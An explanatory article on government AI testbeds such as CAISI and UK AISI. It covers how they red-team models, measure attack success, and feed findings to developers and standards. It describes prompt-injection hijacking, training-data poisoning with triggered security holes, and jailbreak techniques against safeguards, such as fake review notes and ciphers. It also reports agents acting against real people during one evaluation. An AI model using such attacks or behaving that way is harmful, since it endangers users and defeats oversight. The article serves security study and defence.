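# Do government-run AI testbeds improve security, and how do their results reach legal standards?

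## What is a government AI testbed, and who runs one?

A government AI testbed is a facility or programme in which a public body tests AI systems under controlled, repeatable conditions. Testers measure how well the systems work and look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. They also look for abilities that a user could turn against other people, such as breaking into computer networks. Supporters hope the results will make AI systems more secure and eventually give lawmakers a firm basis for legal standards.

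In January 2022, *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) proposed a U.S. federal testbed for the AI models that agencies buy, because the country had no uniform way to check that such systems were secure and robust. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bipartisan bill for a pilot programme of testbeds, defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of a technology's functionality, performance and security. Replicable means that a second team with the same set-up should get about the same result. Transparent presumably means that outsiders can see how the testers got their result. Some official AI testing doesn't meet that standard, because it takes place in classified settings or the report is never published.

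A testbed combines computers, access to a model, people who attack the model, and usually several benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, ExploitBench gives a model a known software flaw and scores whether the model can build a complete working attack from it.

A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, lets a company try out a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The main aim is to get the product into use lawfully. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the British government announced early work on a sandbox for AI agents that defend computer networks.

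Certification decides whether something meets stated requirements. For example, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that the UK Accreditation Service certify private firms that test AI, which would mean judging whether each firm meets the scheme's requirements. A testbed, by contrast, can report that a model resisted nine attacks in ten without anyone having decided whether that rate is good enough.

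### What the testers look for

The weaknesses at issue fall under cyber security, data and misuse.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as write) sort its incoming email. An attacker sends an email with a line telling the agent to download and run a file. The model processes its owner's instructions and the attacker's email as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to separate them. If it follows the email, the attacker has a program running inside the company without having stolen a password. This is called agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal.

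An attacker can poison a model by slipping doctored documents into its training data. A poisoned coding model might, for example, leave a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. A model can also leak its training data. One trained on a hospital's letters may repeat a patient's address to a stranger who words the question well. The Office of Senator Lujan's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, a short case for an earlier version of the bill, mentions both problems, as well as the extraction of classified data.

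In the third kind, misuse, the attacker is the user. Developers build in safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or adding filters that block them. A jailbreak is an input that gets past those safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in a London government building trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Red-teaming is this kind of work, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weak points.

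Official programmes also measure a system's ability to attack others, which is easy to confuse with the system's own security because the word "cyber" covers both. In July 2026 the American and British testing bodies published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They ran Kimi K3 through ExploitBench, among other tests. A high score on ExploitBench indicates a threat to other people's software, but a buyer can't use it to judge whether an email could hijack the model. The assessment also covered safeguards. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quoted its finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests.

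A developer can train a model against a particular jailbreak, but skill at finding software flaws is harder to remove because defenders and ordinary programmers want much the same skill. The realistic responses are to delay the release, limit who gets access, or repair the vulnerable software first. Testing for this kind of skill also requires a different method. To measure what a model could do in the worst case, testers want its safeguards reduced or switched off, and developers frequently supply such versions to the US government. These tests show what a determined attacker might get from the model, but not how much the safeguards would have hindered the attacker.

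### Who runs the tests

The main American body has had three names in three years. After President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticized censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and listed the centre's new duties. In the second half of 2026, as federal agencies adopted the president's preferred term for AI, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some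 experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

The centre's duties barely changed when it was last renamed. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber attacks, biology and chemical weapons. It examines foreign systems for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour. It writes guidelines on measuring and improving security, and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

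Nothing on that list lets CAISSI demand a model, so its access depends on agreements with companies. The first came in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, when the centre was still called CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of unreleased models, and said the new agreements support testing in classified settings. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older agreements continued under renegotiated terms (*U.S. ramps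 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

This was a reversal for an administration that had dropped earlier AI security reviews as too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive traced it to Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Mythos model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release publicly. In the same article, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, complained that the centre would have to define and publish what it was testing for, not just name the companies it was testing with. Soon afterwards, the Commerce Department took its announcement of the May agreements off the web without explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautioned that the deletion did not necessarily mean the end of the programme.

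The centre is small and has recently been unsettled. The White House removed one director in April 2026 after four days, his successor resigned in July, and the head of NIST has filled in since. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, CAISSI gets $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already reported a plan to transfer three senior officials there. Critics fear that political staff or industry could soften the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

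Other parts of NIST run measurement programmes that are not confined to national security. In July 2026 the agency opened one called the AI Technology Evaluation. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Exclusive data is useful because a model whose training data included the questions can score well without having the skill being tested.

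The Energy Department contributes its national laboratories. Senator Luján's office called it the only federal agency with the computing power and data to build and test advanced AI, and the TEST AI Act would pair it with NIST for that reason. CAISSI has instructions to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and on the tests themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's classified networks, belongs to both. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, gives CAISSI regular feedback on its evaluations. Some newer arrangements are more secretive. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified threshold of cyber capability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework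 in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House did not release the text.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which dates from November 2023 and is part of the science ministry, says it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, roughly eight times CAISSI's budget. In October 2026 the Treasury promised it another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The institute tests leading models before and after release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas the institute tested in its first two years, including cyber security, chemistry, biology, autonomous behaviour and influence over people. The institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, which American evaluators also use. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

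Despite its funding, UK AISI has no legal power over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it depends on the companies' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, when Washington dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. The gap was long for a body whose main work is testing models before release, and it resulted from a request by a government with no authority over UK AISI.

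### From a measurement to a law

A test result has no legal force of its own, but it can gain some through a series of steps. The earlier example of the email agent illustrates them.

The lowest level is a measurement standard, in which testers agree on how to measure the problem: which tasks the agent gets, how many attempts the attacker may make, and what counts as a success. It need not specify how low the attack success rate should be. The next level is a guideline. An agency such as NIST might recommend that an agent ask a human before running any program it has downloaded, but developers may ignore the advice. The third level is a voluntary consensus standard, a common text that companies, officials and academics negotiate through a standards body. It is still optional, but a buyer can write it into a contract, and a seller who signs must then comply. The highest level is a legal standard,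 a requirement or benchmark of conduct with the force of law. A legislature or regulator can write one from scratch or make a voluntary standard compulsory by citing it.

In car safety, a single agency handles every step from testing to legal standards. The Associated Press compared AI testing with the work of that agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs cars with crash-test dummies into walls, analyses and publishes the results, and then prescribes national standards. CAISI can run tests, write guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards, but its mandate does not extend to binding ones. It should not be seen as a future regulator, since one of its other duties is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A test finding may also stall at any stage before it becomes a legal standard, and lawmakers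 can bypass the process and impose a duty with no agreed measurement to support it.

### Separate claims

Arguments about government testing often combine several claims that need different evidence. The easiest to support is that tests find weaknesses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but that count supports only this claim.

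The developer then decides whether to fix the weaknesses, and NIST has described such fixes as "voluntary product improvements". Someone has to attack the system again to confirm that a fix worked. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the developer can fix the next version but not the copies people have already downloaded.

The claim that the government's tests cause security to improve is stronger still, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. Developers red-team their own models and might have found the same vulnerability a week later. An attacker who is blocked on one model may also switch to another.

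The claim that findings reach the law is separate from the other claims about testbeds, because a legislature could require a worthless test, and even the most useful fix might stay confidential between a company and its testers.

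## How could testing make an AI system more secure?

Government testers can't repair a company's model, so their findings improve security only if other people act on them. In the most direct case, testers get access to a system, attack it, measure how often the attack works and tell the developer. The developer repairs the weakness, and the testers attack again to see whether the repair holds. Any of these steps can fail, and an early failure is easy to miss because a weak attack and a strong defence both produce a low success rate.

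### Access and attack

Testers can find some weaknesses with the access any customer has, but the work is slow because they often can't tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* called this access necessary for the job. Even with good access, the test result won't describe the system people use if the developer changes the filters between the test and the launch.

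A test attack takes skilled people, time and a safe place to run it. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026 after agents acted against real people during an evaluation, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The attack also has to suit the target. Researchers call a fixed set of attacks static, and they call an attack adaptive if its author keeps revising it against a particular system. The US AI Safety Institute published an exercise that shows how much this tailoring matters, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, in January 2025, a few months before the institute became CAISI. Its staff tested an agent running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a public framework that simulates hijacking attempts on an agent doing office chores.

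The upgraded model resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor did, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks in a simulated workplace and testing them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat settings, which the team hadn't used to develop them. The agent was the same throughout, so the increase came entirely from better attacks.

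Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) found the same pattern in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and their adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The gap between static and adaptive attacks can be smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences on one small model, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was about half as large.

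A falling success rate on known attacks may therefore mean only that the developer trained the model to resist those attacks. A failed adaptive attack isn't proof of security either. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence against hijacking, reports a test in which an automated attacker failed. The attacker got no useful signal about which of its attempts were more promising, so it had nothing to improve on, and the paper does not count this failure as evidence for the defence.

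### What a success rate measures

Suppose each attack on the email agent succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose the developer makes a repair that cuts *p* from 5% to 1%. Against an attacker who sends 25 emails, the chance of a break-in drops from 72% to 22%. Against one who sends 300, it drops from almost 100% to 95%. The repair helps most if something else limits the number of attempts, such as a monitor that detects the first few dozen odd emails.

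The US institute tested how repeated attempts affected success on five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25. The formula gives a much higher rate for *p* = 0.57, because the chance of 25 straight failures would be less than one in a billion.

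The discrepancy arises because 57% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty, while the formula applies to each task separately. If attacks succeeded about 71% of the time on four of the tasks and never on the fifth, the average for one attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts, an attack would almost certainly have succeeded on each of the first four but not on the fifth, so the average would be 80%. The real rates were surely less tidy, but a few tasks on which attacks rarely succeed are enough to hold an average down. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this in jailbreak data. The attacker's chance of failing every attempt at a given request fell exponentially with more attempts, but the average of that chance over all requests fell much more slowly because some requests almost never worked. If one attempt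 in a thousand succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is only about 2.5%.

An average also hides which attacks the agent still fails to resist. CAISI recommended looking at each task separately because resisting a ransom attack matters much more than resisting an attempt to make the agent send a harmless email. In CAISI's own results, attacks often succeeded in getting the agent to download and run a malicious script, which has serious consequences.

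Comparing rates from different tests is harder still. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Those rates are far below 81%, but they include every participant's failed experiments, and an attack generally counted as a success only if the agent's final reply concealed it from the user. Comparing the two sets of numbers therefore can't establish whether agents became more secure between the tests.

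Scoring errors can also make equally secure systems look different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that attackers can break half the time. An automated judge scores 80% of the responses from each system correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. The measured attack success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, which makes one system seem clearly safer.

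The effort an attack takes is a useful second measure, partly because UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so whether a system can be broken no longer separates good safeguards from bad ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards against biological misuse on one, and more than seven hours on the other. A longer attack gives the company more chance to notice and ban the attacker, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert.

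However, the number of hours it takes to find a jailbreak depends on who is attacking. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next person only has to copy it. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit tester FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's own toolkit. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and an expert could find about ten times as many jailbreaks for some models.

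### Report, repair and retest

The developer needs enough detail to reproduce the attack, and someone there has to take it seriously. Government testers with a signed agreement at least know whom to contact, but outsiders often don't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this problem from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, but he still finds that they dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetable for updates and don't guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also give a legal reason for companies to stay silent, since a written record of a known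 risk could later help someone sue them for negligence.

A common scale might settle some of the arguments about severity. Anthropic has published an early draft of one. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed in November 2026 that jailbreaks be rated by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The ratings would still depend heavily on who applied the scale, because developers look better when they rate their own flaws as less severe.

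A repair may be narrow or temporary. A filter that blocks one wording may miss a paraphrase, and a fix in one model may not carry over to the next. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI evaluation, found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A repair can also be too broad. A model that refuses every question about network attacks is of little use to people defending networks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

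Anthropic and OpenAI have both described working with the two governments' testers to repair weaknesses. A retest of such a repair needs two parts. Repeating the original attack shows whether the patch is in place. To learn whether the underlying weakness is gone, the testers have to write new attacks with the patch in mind. This second part takes almost as much work as the first round of testing, and a busy tester is most likely to skip it.

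### Gains without a private repair

Buyers can become more secure without any model changing if they choose a more secure model, but they need published comparisons to do so. UK AISI has primarily shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, so most buyers could not have used them. Private testers publish more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how well 54 models' safeguards resist requests for help with chemical weapons, though it measures only the chance that a single attempt breaks them.

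Buyers have more reason to act on test results about risks to themselves than about risks to others. A company suffers the damage if its email agent is hijacked, but if a stranger uses the same model to plan a chemical attack, other people are harmed, and the company may prefer the cheaper product. A government could discourage this by refusing to buy models that fall below a minimum, which is one of the uses FAR.AI suggests for its proposed standard.

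Developers may also strengthen a system because they expect a test. This could be the largest benefit of testing and the hardest to observe, since developers may fix weaknesses before a test can find them. UK AISI's findings give some reason to think that this effort matters. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and attributed the strength of safeguards mostly to the resources that companies put into them. But a developer who can predict the test may prepare only for that test, which recreates the problem with static attacks.

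Finally, others can reuse testing methods. The US institute fixed bugs in AgentDojo, added tasks such as stealing a user's files, and released the improved code for anyone to use. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on agent security that might inform its guidelines and measurement methods, according to the Federal Register (2026). Attacks can also work on more than one model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models in the hijacking competition were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. Testing the best-defended model can therefore produce attacks that are useful for checking other models, though they would be equally useful to criminals if they leaked.

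### Evidence that a test made the difference

The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours was not necessarily the result of government testing. The two times came from different systems, and UK AISI credits the general progress to extra layers of defence that several companies had added. Some of that work might have happened without government involvement.

Researchers could estimate whether government testing improves security by comparing government-tested systems with similar ones that had only private testing or none. For most leading models, private testing is the relevant comparison, because their developers already do it.

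Suppose that new attacks succeed 40% of the time against a group of models before government testing and 15% afterwards. Over the same months, the rate for similar, privately tested models falls from 40% to 20%. The first group improved by 25 percentage points, but 20 of those would probably have come without the government's test, which leaves about five attributable to it. Every measurement must use the same kind of attack, number of attempts and definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken inconsistent measurement to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

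A suitable comparison group is hard to find. Anthropic and OpenAI work with both governments, and UK AISI also has a partnership with Google DeepMind. Companies that stay outside government testing may already care less about security, which would make the testing look more effective than it is. If those companies adopt the governments' published methods, the testing would look less effective than it is.

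To measure the effect of testing when several similar systems are waiting, testers could draw lots for which to examine first, then compare the groups before testing the rest. A developer could also keep the government's findings from its own red team for a while and record when the team discovers the same flaws. The delay would show how much sooner the government's test allowed a repair. The developer could withhold the findings only from the red team, since it would be irresponsible to withhold a dangerous flaw from the people who fix it.

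### What a government can add

Private testers already compare companies, so comparison alone doesn't justify a public testbed. But government bodies may get fuller data. After the hijacking competition, the organisers gave UK AISI and CAISI all the attacks, while each participating developer received only those on its own models and on open-weight ones. A government tester can use such data to check whether a weakness in one company's models also affects another's, without asking rivals to disclose their weaknesses to each other.

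Classified knowledge is harder for a private firm to match. Intelligence agencies may know which targets a hostile state is pursuing and which methods it uses, and testers can choose their tasks accordingly. But when testers report a weakness, the developer's engineers may not learn enough to reproduce it if they lack security clearance.

A tester's independence from the developer is a matter of degree. A commercial tester may hesitate to offend the developer that pays it. A government tester doesn't need the fee, but under a voluntary agreement it still depends on the developer to allow future tests.

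Governments can also apply pressure that private testers can't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks, with no confidentiality agreement, after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks kept its strict confidentiality terms. They attribute the difference to outside pressure. Comparing two programmes at the same company rules out differences between companies as an explanation. However, the comparison only shows a change in a reporting channel, and the cause was more a threat to the product's sales than a test.

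## Have government tests found weaknesses that developers then fixed?

Government testers have found weaknesses that developers then fixed. The most detailed accounts are two posts that the developers published on the same day, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI published only a few paragraphs referring readers to the companies' posts, and NIST did the same on CAISI's behalf, crediting CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". The companies therefore chose which cases to describe and how to describe them. The testers need the companies' permission to examine the next model, so they had little reason to add anything that might embarrass them.

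### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for a user on its own computer, including on websites where the user has logged in. CAISI got early access in 2025 and used it to learn how the system worked. Its staff then attacked the version that OpenAI had released to the public.

CAISI's staff found two previously unreported security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and used the agent itself to help look for them. At first they thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections would block any attempt to use them. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and this worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

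CAISI reported the attack at once, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. In its post, OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI tested the fix or whether anyone else had exploited the flaws in the meantime.

OpenAI probably fixed the software flaws and left the model about as vulnerable to hijacking as before. The fix was quick, and engineers can often close an ordinary software hole in a day, but nobody has a quick way to stop a model from following planted instructions. Fixing the software would still have stopped this attack, since the attacker needed both weaknesses.

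The case also shows why testers' skills matter. CAISI's team had expertise in both conventional software security and hijacking. A specialist in software security alone might have judged the two flaws harmless, and a specialist in hijacking alone might never have looked for them.

### OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and dealt with misuse. It began in May 2025 and ran through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse dangerous biological requests, and it ran separate monitoring models that could flag or block a conversation. OpenAI could also ban an account that repeatedly triggered the monitors. UK AISI's task was to find universal jailbreaks that got past all of these safeguards.

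OpenAI gave the testers far more than a customer gets:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the monitors' chain of thought, meaning the reasoning that a monitoring model writes out before it decides

OpenAI also switched off individual layers in some tests so that the testers could attack the others directly, and it turned off the automatic bans.

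The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's code, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers, the models that label text as harmful or harmless. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to each kind of change, or whether every report led to one.

UK AISI found a set of universal jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's monitors, and OpenAI used them to improve the monitors and measure the improvement. The testers also attacked the product as a whole, which OpenAI calls an especially useful part of the work. This revealed configuration errors that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. Better-trained monitors might not have helped, because the errors were in how OpenAI had assembled the product.

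In this case, UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end.

UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks near the end of the work, but doing so took sophisticated techniques, and the failed attempts triggered many flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. The repairs therefore mostly improved the chance of catching attackers, and that gain depends on OpenAI acting on the flags and on attackers not opening new accounts. OpenAI didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how large the gain was.

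### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic asked both institutes to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of models that screen conversations with Claude for jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions of the classifiers, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them models with levels of protection ranging from none to full, along with design documents, a list of known weaknesses and the specific requests its policy prohibits.

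It also let the testers see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell how close each attempt came to getting through and adjust the next one. Outsiders can see only whether an attempt got through.

Anthropic's responses varied in depth. Testers found that a false note in the text, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed it, could get harmful material past the early classifiers, and Anthropic patched this weakness. It improved its detection after they disguised harmful requests with ciphers and similar tricks. One universal jailbreak hid the harmful exchange so well that Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard system to address the class of weakness rather than just the one attack. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a strong one, and Anthropic was still working on a fix at the time of the post.

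The restructuring is the most valuable item in either company's account because a new design can stop attacks that nobody has written yet. Anthropic also says that the testers' discovery prompted the change, and none of these cases has a clearer statement of cause.

Anthropic doesn't say in the post how many weaknesses the testers found, which institute found which, or how often attacks worked before and after each repair. The testers did retest newer versions of the classifiers, but Anthropic doesn't report how well those versions resisted attacks.

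### Repairs in 2026

More recent evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. They are more useful than the 2025 posts because they include some results that are unfavorable to the developer.

By 2026 the main concern had moved from biology to cyber attacks. In its system card for GPT-5.5, published in April, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including those an agent would carry out over many steps. OpenAI then made several changes, but the version it gave UK AISI to check had a configuration problem, so UK AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards. The Decoder reported the same events from UK AISI's side.

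Outside red-teamers had also attacked the same safeguards, and the version OpenAI launched blocked every serious jailbreak that the company had verified from their work. This is some evidence that the safeguards worked, but it can't replace a new attempt by the team that had broken the system in six hours.

In the GPT-5.6 card, which followed in July, OpenAI reported that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every one of several rounds of attack and repair, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing attacks on them. The jailbroken model also seemed to perform as well as before on public hacking benchmarks, which matters because a jailbreak that confuses the model is of limited use to a criminal.

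By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, so the underlying weakness remained. The biological safeguards had become harder to break over the 2025 rounds, but the GPT-5.6 card contains no evidence of a similar improvement for cyber.

This may be partly because cyber is harder to defend. AISI has observed that developers can more easily block a category of requests that has few innocent uses. Few people need help growing a dangerous virus, but programmers look for bugs every day. OpenAI deliberately lets ordinary users do a good deal of security work.

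FAR.AI's leaderboard lists no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, whereas UK AISI's experts had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback on the classifiers' decisions. Together, the two results suggest that the safeguards keep out casual attackers but not well-informed experts. In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated bypass of even the best-defended systems.

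### What the 40-fold figure covers

People who argue that safeguards are improving often cite the roughly 40-fold rise in attack time reported in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One model took an expert 10 minutes to break, and another took more than seven hours. The figure covers only requests for help with biological misuse, and AISI doesn't name the two models.

The institute published three other comparisons, which get less attention. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his UK AISI team's work, Davies (2025) gave a time missing from the report.

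| What differs | Easier to break | Harder to break | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date (biological misuse, two models six months apart) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 40 |
| Developer (biological misuse, two recent models) | 30 minutes | about 5 hours | 10 |
| Type of request (same model) | 10 minutes for a non-biological request | 5 hours for a biological one | 30 |
| Access (open-weight model and well-defended closed model) | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

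The third row shows that a single model can be 30 times harder to break on biological requests than on another kind of request, which is nearly as large a difference as the six-month gain in the first row. Testers would have seen rapid progress in 2025 if they tried only biological requests, but might have seen hardly any with other requests. AISI also found malicious requests that some systems answered without a jailbreak.

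The first row also compares two different tasks. On the older model, the tester only had to apply a publicly known weakness, and the model complied with 98% of the harmful requests. On the newer model, the tester had to invent an attack, which achieved 89% compliance. If nobody had published the first weakness, the tester would have needed more than 10 minutes to break the older model, and the ratio would have been smaller. Still, attackers can use public jailbreaks too, so blocking the known ones is an improvement.

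The 40-fold rise comes from one pair of models and one attack on each, so it can't establish a trend or justify expecting another such rise in the next six months. UK AISI needed six hours to get past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in April 2026, much longer than the 10 minutes it needed for a non-biological request in 2025, but the models and requests differed. On GPT-5.6, the testers again often succeeded within hours.

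AISI cautions that the percentages measure only how often the model complied, and that the answers it gave can be wrong or unusable by a novice. Davies described attack time as a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

### The public competitions

UK AISI also sponsored a competition, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, in which members of the public attacked AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI.

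The organisers wrote 44 scenarios in which an agent had simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, the agent had access to medical records, and the attacker had to make it disclose another patient's records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge scored the entries, and government experts were available to settle appeals. The British and American institutes coordinated the judging.

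More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded, and participants broke every model on every type of behaviour that the organisers had chosen. The paper's own success rate, which counts sessions rather than attempts, averaged 12.7%. It was 5.7% for attacks that a participant typed straight into the chat and 27.1% for instructions hidden in material that the agent read, such as a web page or a log file. The email agent faces this second kind of attack.

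The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours after one attack, and on nearly all of them after ten. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, so developers whose models had not been attacked could still learn from the results.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition held later in 2025 with support from UK AISI and CAISI. Participants made 8,648 successful attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

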